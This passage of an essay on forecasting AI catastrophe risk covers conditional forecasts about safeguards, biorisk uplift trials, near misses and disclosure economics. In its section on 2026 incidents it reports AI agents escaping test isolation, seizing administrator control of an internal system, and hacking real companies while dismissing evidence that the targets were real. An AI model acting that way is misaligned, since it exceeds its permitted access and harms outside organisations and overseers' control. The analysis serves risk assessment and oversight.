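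Doubt about screening is reasonable. In the United States, screening was largely voluntary for decades, with no binding enforcement, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. The Biden administration later made some federal funding depend on buying from suppliers that comply with its screening framework, and a Trump executive order put more emphasis on enforcement. These partial measures fall between the study's two conditions, so a forecaster has to add an intermediate case or decide which condition is closer.

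### Doing the weighting

The simpler calculation treats all the mitigations as one package. If the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the whole package is in force, the annual risk is

**0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 1.25% = 0.825%**

At 80% confidence in the safeguard package, the risk is 0.57%. Each additional ten percentage points of confidence lowers the risk by 0.085 percentage points. These estimates assume that AI can help half of non-experts make influenza, so a forecaster who doubts this must also weight the forecast by the probability that AI has that capability.

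They are also approximate, because 0.4% and 1.25% are group medians and may come from different experts. The three invented experts below give the same medians as the study.

| | Risk with mitigations | Risk without | Weighted half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.25% | 0.675% |
| Expert B | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Expert C | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Median | 0.4% | 1.25% | 0.675% |

Weighting the medians gives 0.825%, but the median of the experts' own weighted forecasts is 0.675%. Means don't have this problem if everyone uses the same w. The mean here is 1.375% either way, though most of that comes from Expert C. The right procedure is to weight each person's forecasts using that person's own w, then take the median. This requires the individual answers, which summaries rarely include.

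A conditional forecast doesn't isolate the safeguard's effect. For example, governments might well pass a strict screening law because an attack had nearly succeeded. A respondent who imagines that world may give a fairly high risk "with mitigations" even while believing that screening works very well. Survey designers can reduce this problem by asking respondents to suppose that the law passed for an unrelated reason.

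### A capability that arrived early

Most respondents expected AI to match the top team on the virology test after 2030, but it had done so by April 2025. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the test, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio together confirmed that o3 matched the top team.

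TIME reported that human-caused pandemics could now be five times more likely than a year earlier. That matches the experts' answers of 0.3% and 1.5%, but they gave those answers before they knew how soon the condition would be met. A forecaster who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s and sees it pass in 2025 should conclude that AI is moving faster than they thought. They should also consider that the test may have been easier than they assumed, which would make passing it weaker evidence that AI can help an amateur in a laboratory.

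A later trial tested laboratory work directly. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks and the necessary materials to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Of the people with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, which is four people and five if the groups were about equal in size. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that the models doubled the success rate, but it makes a very large effect unlikely.

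In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how the institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came in. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with language models. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Virologists did worst, at 30% and 40%, even though they knew the most about the work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, raises the idea of using forecasting experts as a partial substitute for domain experts. The result gives that idea some support, though only 17 virologists took part.

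The same people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks. After seeing the trial results, 65 of them answered again: 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small revision given how wrong they had been about the trial. They may have changed their estimates so little because they saw laboratory skill as only one of several things an attacker needs. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which language models made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median risk estimate only roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

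Some of the models in the trial had no safeguards, so it is evidence about R₀, the risk when the safeguards are off, but it does not change w.

### The 2026 panel on AI catastrophe

Surveys about AI catastrophes in general specify the safeguards much less carefully, if at all. The University of Queensland (2026) reports one that specified them loosely. The experts surveyed judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. The experts judged five of the 24 that likely if people adopted "pragmatic mitigations", a label that could cover many different policies. One of the thresholds for a catastrophe was also fairly low, at $100 billion in losses.

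The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
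|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100. By 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

One can weight these figures in the same way as the biorisk study's. In an earlier wave, described in *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, leaving 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario is between the risks in the other two, the overall probability by 2100 is between about 3.8% and 7.8%. This estimate is rough because it mixes means with medians and old answers with new ones.

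Neither scenario specifies any safeguards. Two respondents could agree that the risk by 2100, given rapid progress, is 2% with good safeguards and 20% with poor ones, yet give different forecasts. One who is 90% confident of good safeguards would answer 3.8%, while one who is 40% confident would answer 12.8%. Like the optimist and the pessimist, they would disagree only about the safeguards, but the survey would not show this. Similar assumptions did affect the actual answers, as some panellists wrote that they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

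Capability alone doesn't explain the fivefold increase, either. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress would leave less time for policy and society to adapt, so many respondents probably assumed weaker safeguards in the rapid scenario.

The panel did forecast one safeguard separately. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This probability doesn't measure how much a restriction would reduce the risk. Even a clearly written question can also exclude the intervention that actually happens. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

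A better survey would vary the safeguards as well as the speed of progress. It could ask for the risk given rapid progress, first assuming that outside evaluators have confirmed that monitoring covers all of a developer's internal agents, and then assuming that they have not. Outsiders could answer both questions, and forecasters with inside access, such as the automated ones in Abaluck's proposal, could supply w.

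### Whether governments should use these numbers

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on probabilities of human extinction from AI. A forecaster could justify a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does, or from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but the median expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

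They argue that a good track record doesn't help much, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who overestimate rare events. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another is identical but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart reliably would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and around a trillion with another.

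Those figures are so large because the two forecasters give the same answer 99% of the time. Scoring them only on rare events would be far quicker. If 300 independent events each have a true probability of one in a million, probably none will happen. A forecaster who gave each event a 1% chance would have implied only about a 5% chance of that result, so the record would favor a forecaster who said one in a million by about 20 to 1. The harder part of the objection still stands, though, because skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

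Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government can't legitimately restrict AI development without giving people a better explanation than an expert's hunch, because the restrictions would heavily burden people who may reasonably reject the forecast. They do not object to companies or other private decision makers using such forecasts.

A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and expect restrictions to increase the risk, even though they consider it impossible to estimate. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a political principle, and anyone who thinks a government must also justify leaving people exposed to a danger will not accept it.

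Forecasters can also show how they reached their estimates. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics started by a lone attacker or a very small group. Its six inputs include how many people have the relevant training, how many of them would try, and how many the authorities would stop. In the model, the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gives attackers substantial help in the laboratory and in planning, and nobody adds further mitigations. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates of the two probabilities were 0.1% and 0.6%.

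A sceptic can dispute individual inputs to Righetti's estimate rather than just accept or reject the final number, which partly provides the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. But many of the inputs are still judgements, and the uncertainty is still large, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure.

Their objection applies most strongly to a single number for extinction, and less to a bounded event such as an epidemic, where past attacks, laboratory trials and crime statistics provide some evidence. Even so, the middle half of the forecasts in the wet-lab survey ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and a government would be unwise to base a costly policy on their median. As with the nuclear model, comparing the risk with and without a given safeguard is safer, because a shared tendency to exaggerate the danger would at least partly cancel out in the ratio.

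Another reader of the essay doubted that such comparisons are possible for AI, because there is no natural "no mitigation" case to compare against. Companies make their models more controllable anyway, since customers want products that do what they ask. This is a good objection to asking about a world with no safeguards, but it is much weaker when the question removes one named safeguard and leaves everything else as it is.

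### Forecasters' record on AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, since milestones happen often enough to score forecasters on them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
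| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were too low, but most people's were even lower. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium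 problems in September 2026. The institute's expert panel came closer, with a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and other forecasts look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7%, and was fairly close on several other tests. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low, and this error matters for forecasting catastrophic misuse. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or GDP by now.

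Forecasters have therefore tended to expect AI to pass tests later than it did, while the people who forecast the wet-lab trial overestimated how much AI would help novices. These errors push a risk estimate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think they cancel out. Forecasters should expect dangerous capabilities sooner than they otherwise would, but shouldn't assume that attacks get easier as fast as test scores improve.

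None of this tests how well people judge whether a safeguard is in force. Someone could have an excellent record forecasting benchmarks and revenue and still estimate w no better than anyone else.

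## What near misses and years without a catastrophe show

Nobody has yet used an AI model to kill a thousand people, and no AI system has permanently escaped human control. This record gives forecasters a little reason to think such catastrophes are unlikely, but much less than most people would guess.

### Counting clean years

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p every year. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and it falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the yearly risk were higher than 3/n, a clean record would have been a surprise of less than one in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

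**After n years without an event, a yearly risk of up to about 3/n is still plausible.**

Even for nuclear weapons, a clean record can't rule out a high annual risk. In a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), Elise Rowan counts 70 years without an accidental detonation or an accidental, mistaken or unauthorized launch. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a risk as high as about 4% a year. The United States would need three million years without such an event to support the government's one-in-a-million standard from the record alone.

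General-purpose AI models have been in wide use for about four years, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The shortcut is too rough for so few years, but the exact calculation allows a yearly risk of up to 53%. Confidence in a lower figure therefore has to come from something other than the record of years without a catastrophe, although the calculation gives no reason to believe the risk is near 53%.

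The record also does very little to settle the disagreement between the optimist, who puts the yearly risk at 1 in 5,000, and the pessimist, who puts it at 1 in 50. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 99.9% on the optimist's estimate and 92% on the pessimist's, so the record favours the optimist by only 1.08 to 1. It would take about 150 years without a catastrophe to favour the optimist by 20 to 1.

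All of this assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is plainly false for AI. Suppose instead that it triples each year, as models improve and developers give them more access. Four years without a catastrophe would then provide about as much evidence about next year's risk as half a year without one at next year's risk level. A chatbot that could only answer questions also had few opportunities to do serious damage, so its good behaviour is poor evidence about agents that work for days inside a company's systems.

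### Hellman's teetering coin

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman treats each year of nuclear deterrence since 1955 as a coin toss, where tails means no nuclear war. Sixty-six tails in a row reveal little about the chance of heads, but near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, when the coin teetered on its edge before falling, provide more information.

Concorde had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when one crash turned it, statistically, from the safest airliner into the most dangerous. A tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought down the aircraft. Concorde's tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Before the crash, an analyst could have taken the rates of the first two steps from Concorde's own history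 and estimated the rates of the other two from fires on other aircraft. The result would have been rough, but much better than an estimate based on zero crashes.

In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) puts the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range of 0.3% to 3%, by arguing that 10% is too high and 0.1% too low. At 10% a year, the chance of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war would be less than 1 in 500. At 0.1% a year, the world could expect to go about a thousand years without one. Since there has been one major crisis in 66 years, a thousand years would bring about 15, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

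The upper limit is based on the years without a nuclear war, but the lower one depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and the people who managed it disagreed about that. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in a hundred. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, Kennedy's odds give a yearly risk of 0.5% to 0.8%, while Bundy's give 0.015%, well below Hellman's lower limit. Neither man knew at the time that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to favor Kennedy's higher estimate, but it doesn't show how strongly to favor it.

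Some of Hellman's inputs rest on little evidence. He suggests a 25% chance that the submarine B-59 would have fired its torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it, but that estimate relies on a single event with one main witness. Partial failures are good evidence about steps that have happened often, like Concorde's tyre bursts, but the method still relies on judgement for steps that have happened once or never.

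### Danger, or safeguards working?

People who agree on what happened in a near miss can draw opposite conclusions from it. Rowan quotes a former Air Force chief of staff who called the possibility of an unauthorised missile launch "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". But two former defence secretaries, Robert McNamara and William Perry, have stressed the role of luck.

A near miss tests several safeguards at once, and some of them fail. If a safeguard has worked in all 98 of its trials, the uniform-prior rule puts its chance of failing next time at 1%. One more success lowers that estimate to 0.99%, while one failure raises it to about 2%. So when three trusted safeguards fail and a fourth holds, as at Goldsboro, the forecaster should become much more worried about the three and only slightly less worried about the fourth.

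A near miss is reassuring when an early safeguard stops the problem and several others remain. Most of NORAD's false alarms from 1977 to 1983 never got past the lowest stage, which is decent evidence that its operators could recognise a false alarm.

It also matters whether a safeguard stopped the event. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it. The fighters never met because the spy plane got out in time. No safeguard prevented the clash, so the case shouldn't be counted as a safeguard's success.

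### Records that end with nobody to read them

A clean record is hard to interpret when the catastrophe is extinction, because only survivors can examine it. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 5% chance of extinction every year. After 60 years, about 46 still have inhabitants, and all 46 have a clean record. Their inhabitants see what they would see on a completely safe planet, which can make a clean record seem like no evidence at all about extinction.

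That conclusion may go too far. If the example also included 1,000 safe planets, all of them and 46 dangerous ones would have inhabitants after 60 years, so someone picked at random from the inhabited planets would be about 96% likely to be on a safe one. The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point with a prisoner who survives a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Philosophers disagree about whether people on a single planet may reason as if someone had picked them at random from many.

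Most forecasts can avoid the dispute. If the question is about an attack that kills 1,000 people, almost everyone would survive to record it, so the rule of three applies as usual. Most people would survive even a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. For extinction itself, a cautious forecaster can give the years without a catastrophe little weight and look at partial failures instead. That evidence is also lopsided, because survivors can count how often the earlier safeguards failed but can't have seen the last one fail.

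### Near misses that stay secret

Hellman's method needs a count of near misses, and outsiders see only some of them. If near misses happen λ times a year and a share s of them becomes public, outsiders hear of sλ a year. After n years of silence, the rule of three allows a true rate of up to

**λ = 3 / (s × n)**

If every near miss were made public, two years without a report would limit the rate of near misses to about 1.5 a year. If only one in ten becomes public, the same record is compatible with up to about 15 a year.

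The share of near misses that become public, s, depends on how many are noticed and how many of those are published. A developer that notices 30% of its near misses and publishes a third of those has an s of 10%. If closer monitoring let it notice 60%, s could double to 20% even if it still published only a third of the near misses it noticed.

Public records can leave out a large number of nuclear weapons incidents. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving US Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, about 300 a year, which became public only through a freedom of information request. They included mechanical failures, security lapses and violations of safety rules, some of them intentional. The Defense Department's best-known public list, described in Unredacted (2013), has 32 accidents, all from before 1980.

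The two lists cover different kinds of events, though. The 32 were accidents of the kind that happened at Goldsboro. The 1,500 were "Dull Swords", the Air Force's term for minor incidents. According to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, these can involve a vehicle with no nuclear weapon on board. If, hypothetically, one in a hundred was serious, that would be three serious incidents a year. A long list of minor incidents is also partly a good sign, because it means people are reporting them.

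Even an internal list of incidents can omit the worst incident. In August 2007 a bomber flew from Minot, North Dakota, to Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that its crew did not know were on board. FAS's *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear* reports that when a researcher asked the responsible command for all its incidents since 1992, the list included many Dull Swords (minor incidents) but not the Minot flight. An officer explained off the record that the flight had no formal category because "they" didn't quite know what to call it.

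### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that models from four developers had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each case the test should have kept the model off the open internet.

| | Intended isolation | What failed | Who disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | No internet, apart from a controlled route for installing software | Agents exploited an unknown flaw in that route | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 3 days and 8 days after the intrusion ended |
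| Anthropic, four incidents from January on | No internet | A setup error left the connection open | Anthropic on 30 July and 9 September | More than three months for the earliest of the first three, about eight months for the fourth |
| Meta, one incident | No internet | The same error | Meta on 5 August | Meta gave no date for the break-in |
| Google, three incidents in May | No internet | The same error | Google on 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry | About four months |

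Hugging Face, the victim in the OpenAI case, was the first to report it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI agent and stated that the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI (2026) then identified the models as its own and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI's later technical report dates that discovery to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page account with a short list of updates from OpenAI.

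The technical report also describes earlier warnings. According to OpenAI, agents had reached the internet without permission in May, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to one of the hacking tests and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and they shut that system down. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. A forecaster using Hellman's method would have wanted all of those dates, but none was public before the break-in.

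Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that Anthropic began on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. By the next day, it had found three incidents. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. The Casar letter asked whether these were the only incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in records that its first search had missed. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September.

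In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had believed they were in a simulation. But in September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real. Forecasters should therefore expect a developer's first account of an incident to change.

The other two developers, Meta and Google, published less. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague", though Meta told Fortune (2026) that a full retrospective would follow. Google had known about its incident since late July. According to a post by the programmer Simon Willison that quotes the Wall Street Journal (Willison, 2026), Google stayed quiet because its model did no harm and stopped as soon as it identified a real company.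 A developer that publishes only harmful incidents will leave out most near misses.

Eight of the nine break-ins in the table came from a single fault. Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used tests from an outside firm, Irregular, whose environments had internet access by mistake. *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (The Nightly, 2026) reports that Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same" problem as Anthropic's. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed Google's case involved the same issues. As evidence about whether isolation holds, the eight count as roughly one failure, and OpenAI's case is another. A further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, doesn't count because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

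### How far to change a forecast

The argument over nuclear near misses is now being repeated about AI. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) treated the break-ins as a warning and wrote that the country cannot wait for "a more consequential incident" before setting rules for testing and disclosure. In its July post, Anthropic saw grounds for "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped by itself. A forecaster can learn more by considering isolation, harm and unreported cases separately.

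Estimates of how often isolation fails should change sharply. Suppose the leading developers use ten separate test setups between them (an invented number), and at least two leaked within a year. If each setup had a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the probability of two or more leaks would be 0.4%. If each had a 20% chance, it would be 62%, or about 150 times as high. Someone who had thought the 1% rate nine times as likely as the 20% rate should now think the 20% rate about sixteen times as likely as the 1% rate. Developers have since tightened their test environments, so the rate for 2027 may be lower, but they need to provide evidence of the reduction.

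The chance that a catastrophe follows a leak should change much less. None of the nine break-ins came close to mass harm, but few forecasters would have expected them to. If a forecaster puts that chance at 1% and treats the estimate as equivalent to evidence from 98 trials without a catastrophe, nine more such trials lower it only to about 0.9%. Even this small drop is too large, because the models were trying to solve a test and had no reason to do wider damage.

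A model's decision to stop is also not a reliable safeguard. Developers can rerun an AI near miss, unlike a nuclear one. When Anthropic restarted its newest model from earlier points in the incident, the model carried on attacking in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been lucky. In a simulated version of another incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, though the later models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

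A large change in the probability of one step can produce a much smaller change in the total risk. In an invented example, a forecaster puts the yearly risk of a loss-of-control catastrophe at 0.1% and attributes a twentieth of that to leaks from tests. If the forecaster then raises the chance of a leak from 1% to 20%, the risk from leaks rises from 0.005% to 0.1%, and the total roughly doubles, to 0.195%. A forecaster who thought tests were the main danger would have to raise the total far more.

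Estimates of how many earlier cases went unreported should rise a lot. By the end of June 2026, at least five of the nine break-ins had happened, and the public had heard of none of them. Anthropic and Google did not know about their own cases until late July, so secrecy was not the reason. Almost everything that came out afterwards did so because one victim noticed an intrusion and announced it.

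The number of hidden cases probably differs by developer. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found all four known incidents again, but no others as serious. Under the uniform-prior rule, finding four out of four gives an average miss rate of one in six, which suggests about one more case, though a miss rate of up to 45% is plausible. Finding these four was also somewhat easier than finding unknown cases, because the searchers already knew what the four looked like. Outsiders have less evidence about developers that have not described such a search. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, and METR wants companies to log them systematically.

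Delays in disclosure make recent months look safer than they were. Anthropic's January break-in took about eight months to become public, so a forecaster working in December 2026 should treat the incident count for every month since April as incomplete.

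## What a developer's silence shows

The Casar letter asked Anthropic whether its three break-ins were the only ones, and Anthropic had not fully answered. Forecasters often meet gaps like this and have to decide whether to count them as evidence. Economists have a well-known argument that people should count such gaps as evidence and assume the worst, but it depends on several premises, only some of which hold for AI safeguards.

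### Why silence could be bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples after the sale. If the seller promises "at least six", a buyer should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

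When there are many sellers, the best ones disclose first and the rest follow. Smith illustrates this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0.

1. Suppose only students above 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, and an outsider will assume that figure for each of them.
2. Silent students with more than 2.9 now look worse than they are, so they reveal their grades too. The average among the silent falls to 2.45.
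3. Students between 2.45 and 2.9 do the same. Each round halves the remaining distance to 2.0, until only the weakest students have nothing to gain by speaking.

Economists call this process unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response to that is to reveal everything.

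Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the omitted facts are no better than the worst one reported. Readers of a developer's safety report can use the same rule. If a developer is known to have tested its monitoring on ten kinds of sabotage and reports three results, a sceptical reader should assume the other seven were no better than the worst of the three.

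For full unravelling, firms' disclosures must be true, outsiders must be able to check them, and disclosing must cost the firm nothing. The firm must know how good its product is, and outsiders must know that it knows. Outsiders must also notice when the firm withholds something, assume the worst, and respond in a way that hurts the firm. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists further assumptions, such as that quality has a single dimension and that buyers know how widely it varies.

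### Which premises hold for safeguards

Disclosure usually has some drawback for the developer. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that even a small disclosure cost stops the unravelling partway. Suppose safeguard quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and disclosing hurts a developer as much as seeming 10 points better would help it. A developer then discloses only if its quality is at least 20, and the silent ones average 10. If the harm is equivalent to 30 points, the cut-off rises to 60 and the silent average to 30. At 50 points or more, no developer discloses, so silence carries no information about quality.

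A developer that describes its safeguards in detail may help attackers and rivals, so doing this could cause a lot of harm. Publishing a test result is usually much less harmful.

The developer may also have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would not affect their firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. In Smith's version of the model, a firm that knows nothing can't prove it, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one that knows nothing. If a fifth of developers don't know their own quality on the 0 to 100 scale, those that do know stay silent when their quality is below about 31. About 45% of the silent developers then don't know their own quality.

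This premise is often false for AI developers. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in that its first search had missed, so a confident "yes" to the question in the Casar letter would have been wrong. But ignorance is a weaker excuse for a developer than for a firm in Dye's model, where ignorant firms are average in quality. A developer that doesn't know how often its monitoring fails has probably not tested it well, and untested safeguards tend to be worse than tested ones. Some ignorance may be deliberate. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which a duty to disclose leads firms to collect less information, as when a drug company runs fewer studies of side effects.

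Outsiders can't easily check most claims about safeguards. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our safeguards are robust" is much closer to the doctor's claim. A developer with weak safeguards can say it as easily as one with strong safeguards, so neither making the claim nor staying silent proves much. A catch rate confirmed by an outside evaluator is more like the diamond's weight.

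Grossman proposes warranties for claims that nobody can check. A carmaker may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers should be suspicious if it won't. A developer could similarly offer large rewards to anyone who defeats its classifiers. This works for small failures that outsiders can demonstrate, but not for a catastrophe, because the damage would far exceed what the company could pay.

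The weakest assumption in reading silence as bad news is probably that the audience will penalize it. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants have usually not published their hygiene inspection results until regulators forced them to, and that patients may keep believing their own hospital is above average whether or not it publishes its scores. Most customers of an AI developer choose a model for its abilities and price. An outside forecaster may assume the worst about a silent developer, but this does the developer no harm, so it puts no pressure on the developer to disclose.

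A whole industry can also prefer silence. Cigarette makers avoided discussing long-term harm even when their own brand was less harmful than others, because raising the subject would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. The developer with the best safeguards has a similar reason not to publish how often those safeguards fail.

The premises apply fairly well to the summary result of a test that the developer is known to have run on a public product, but poorly to the inner workings of an internal monitoring system.

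### An experiment on silence

Even if the other premises held, people might not be sceptical enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a simple laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. The researchers recorded both players' actions and their beliefs about each other.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling stopped early. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. How much senders withheld closely followed their beliefs about how receivers would act, and those beliefs were accurate on average.

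An invented example shows how slightly naive receivers keep senders silent. The sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and wants the receiver to guess high. If senders stay silent on 1 and 2, the right guess after silence is 1.5. A sender with a 2 would then do better by revealing it, so only senders with a 1 would stay silent. But if receivers guess 2.4 after silence, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it and stays silent.

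The experiment can't show how regulators or professional forecasters would behave, since they have more at stake and more time to think. The finding about feedback is still worrying for forecasters of AI risk, who seldom learn what a silent developer was withholding. Anyone who has never had that feedback should suspect their first reaction to silence is too mild, at least where the premises roughly hold. Assuming the worst can be a serious mistake when they don't, as it was with Iraq's suspected weapons.

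### When secrecy protects the public

Developers' best defence of their silence is that publishing details of their safeguards would help attackers. Security experts have one saying that supports this, "loose lips sink ships", and another that opposes it, "there is no security through obscurity".

The first saying comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This works well because a key is small and easy to replace. A classifier has nothing like a key, so if attackers learn which requests it tends to miss, the developer may have to retrain it.

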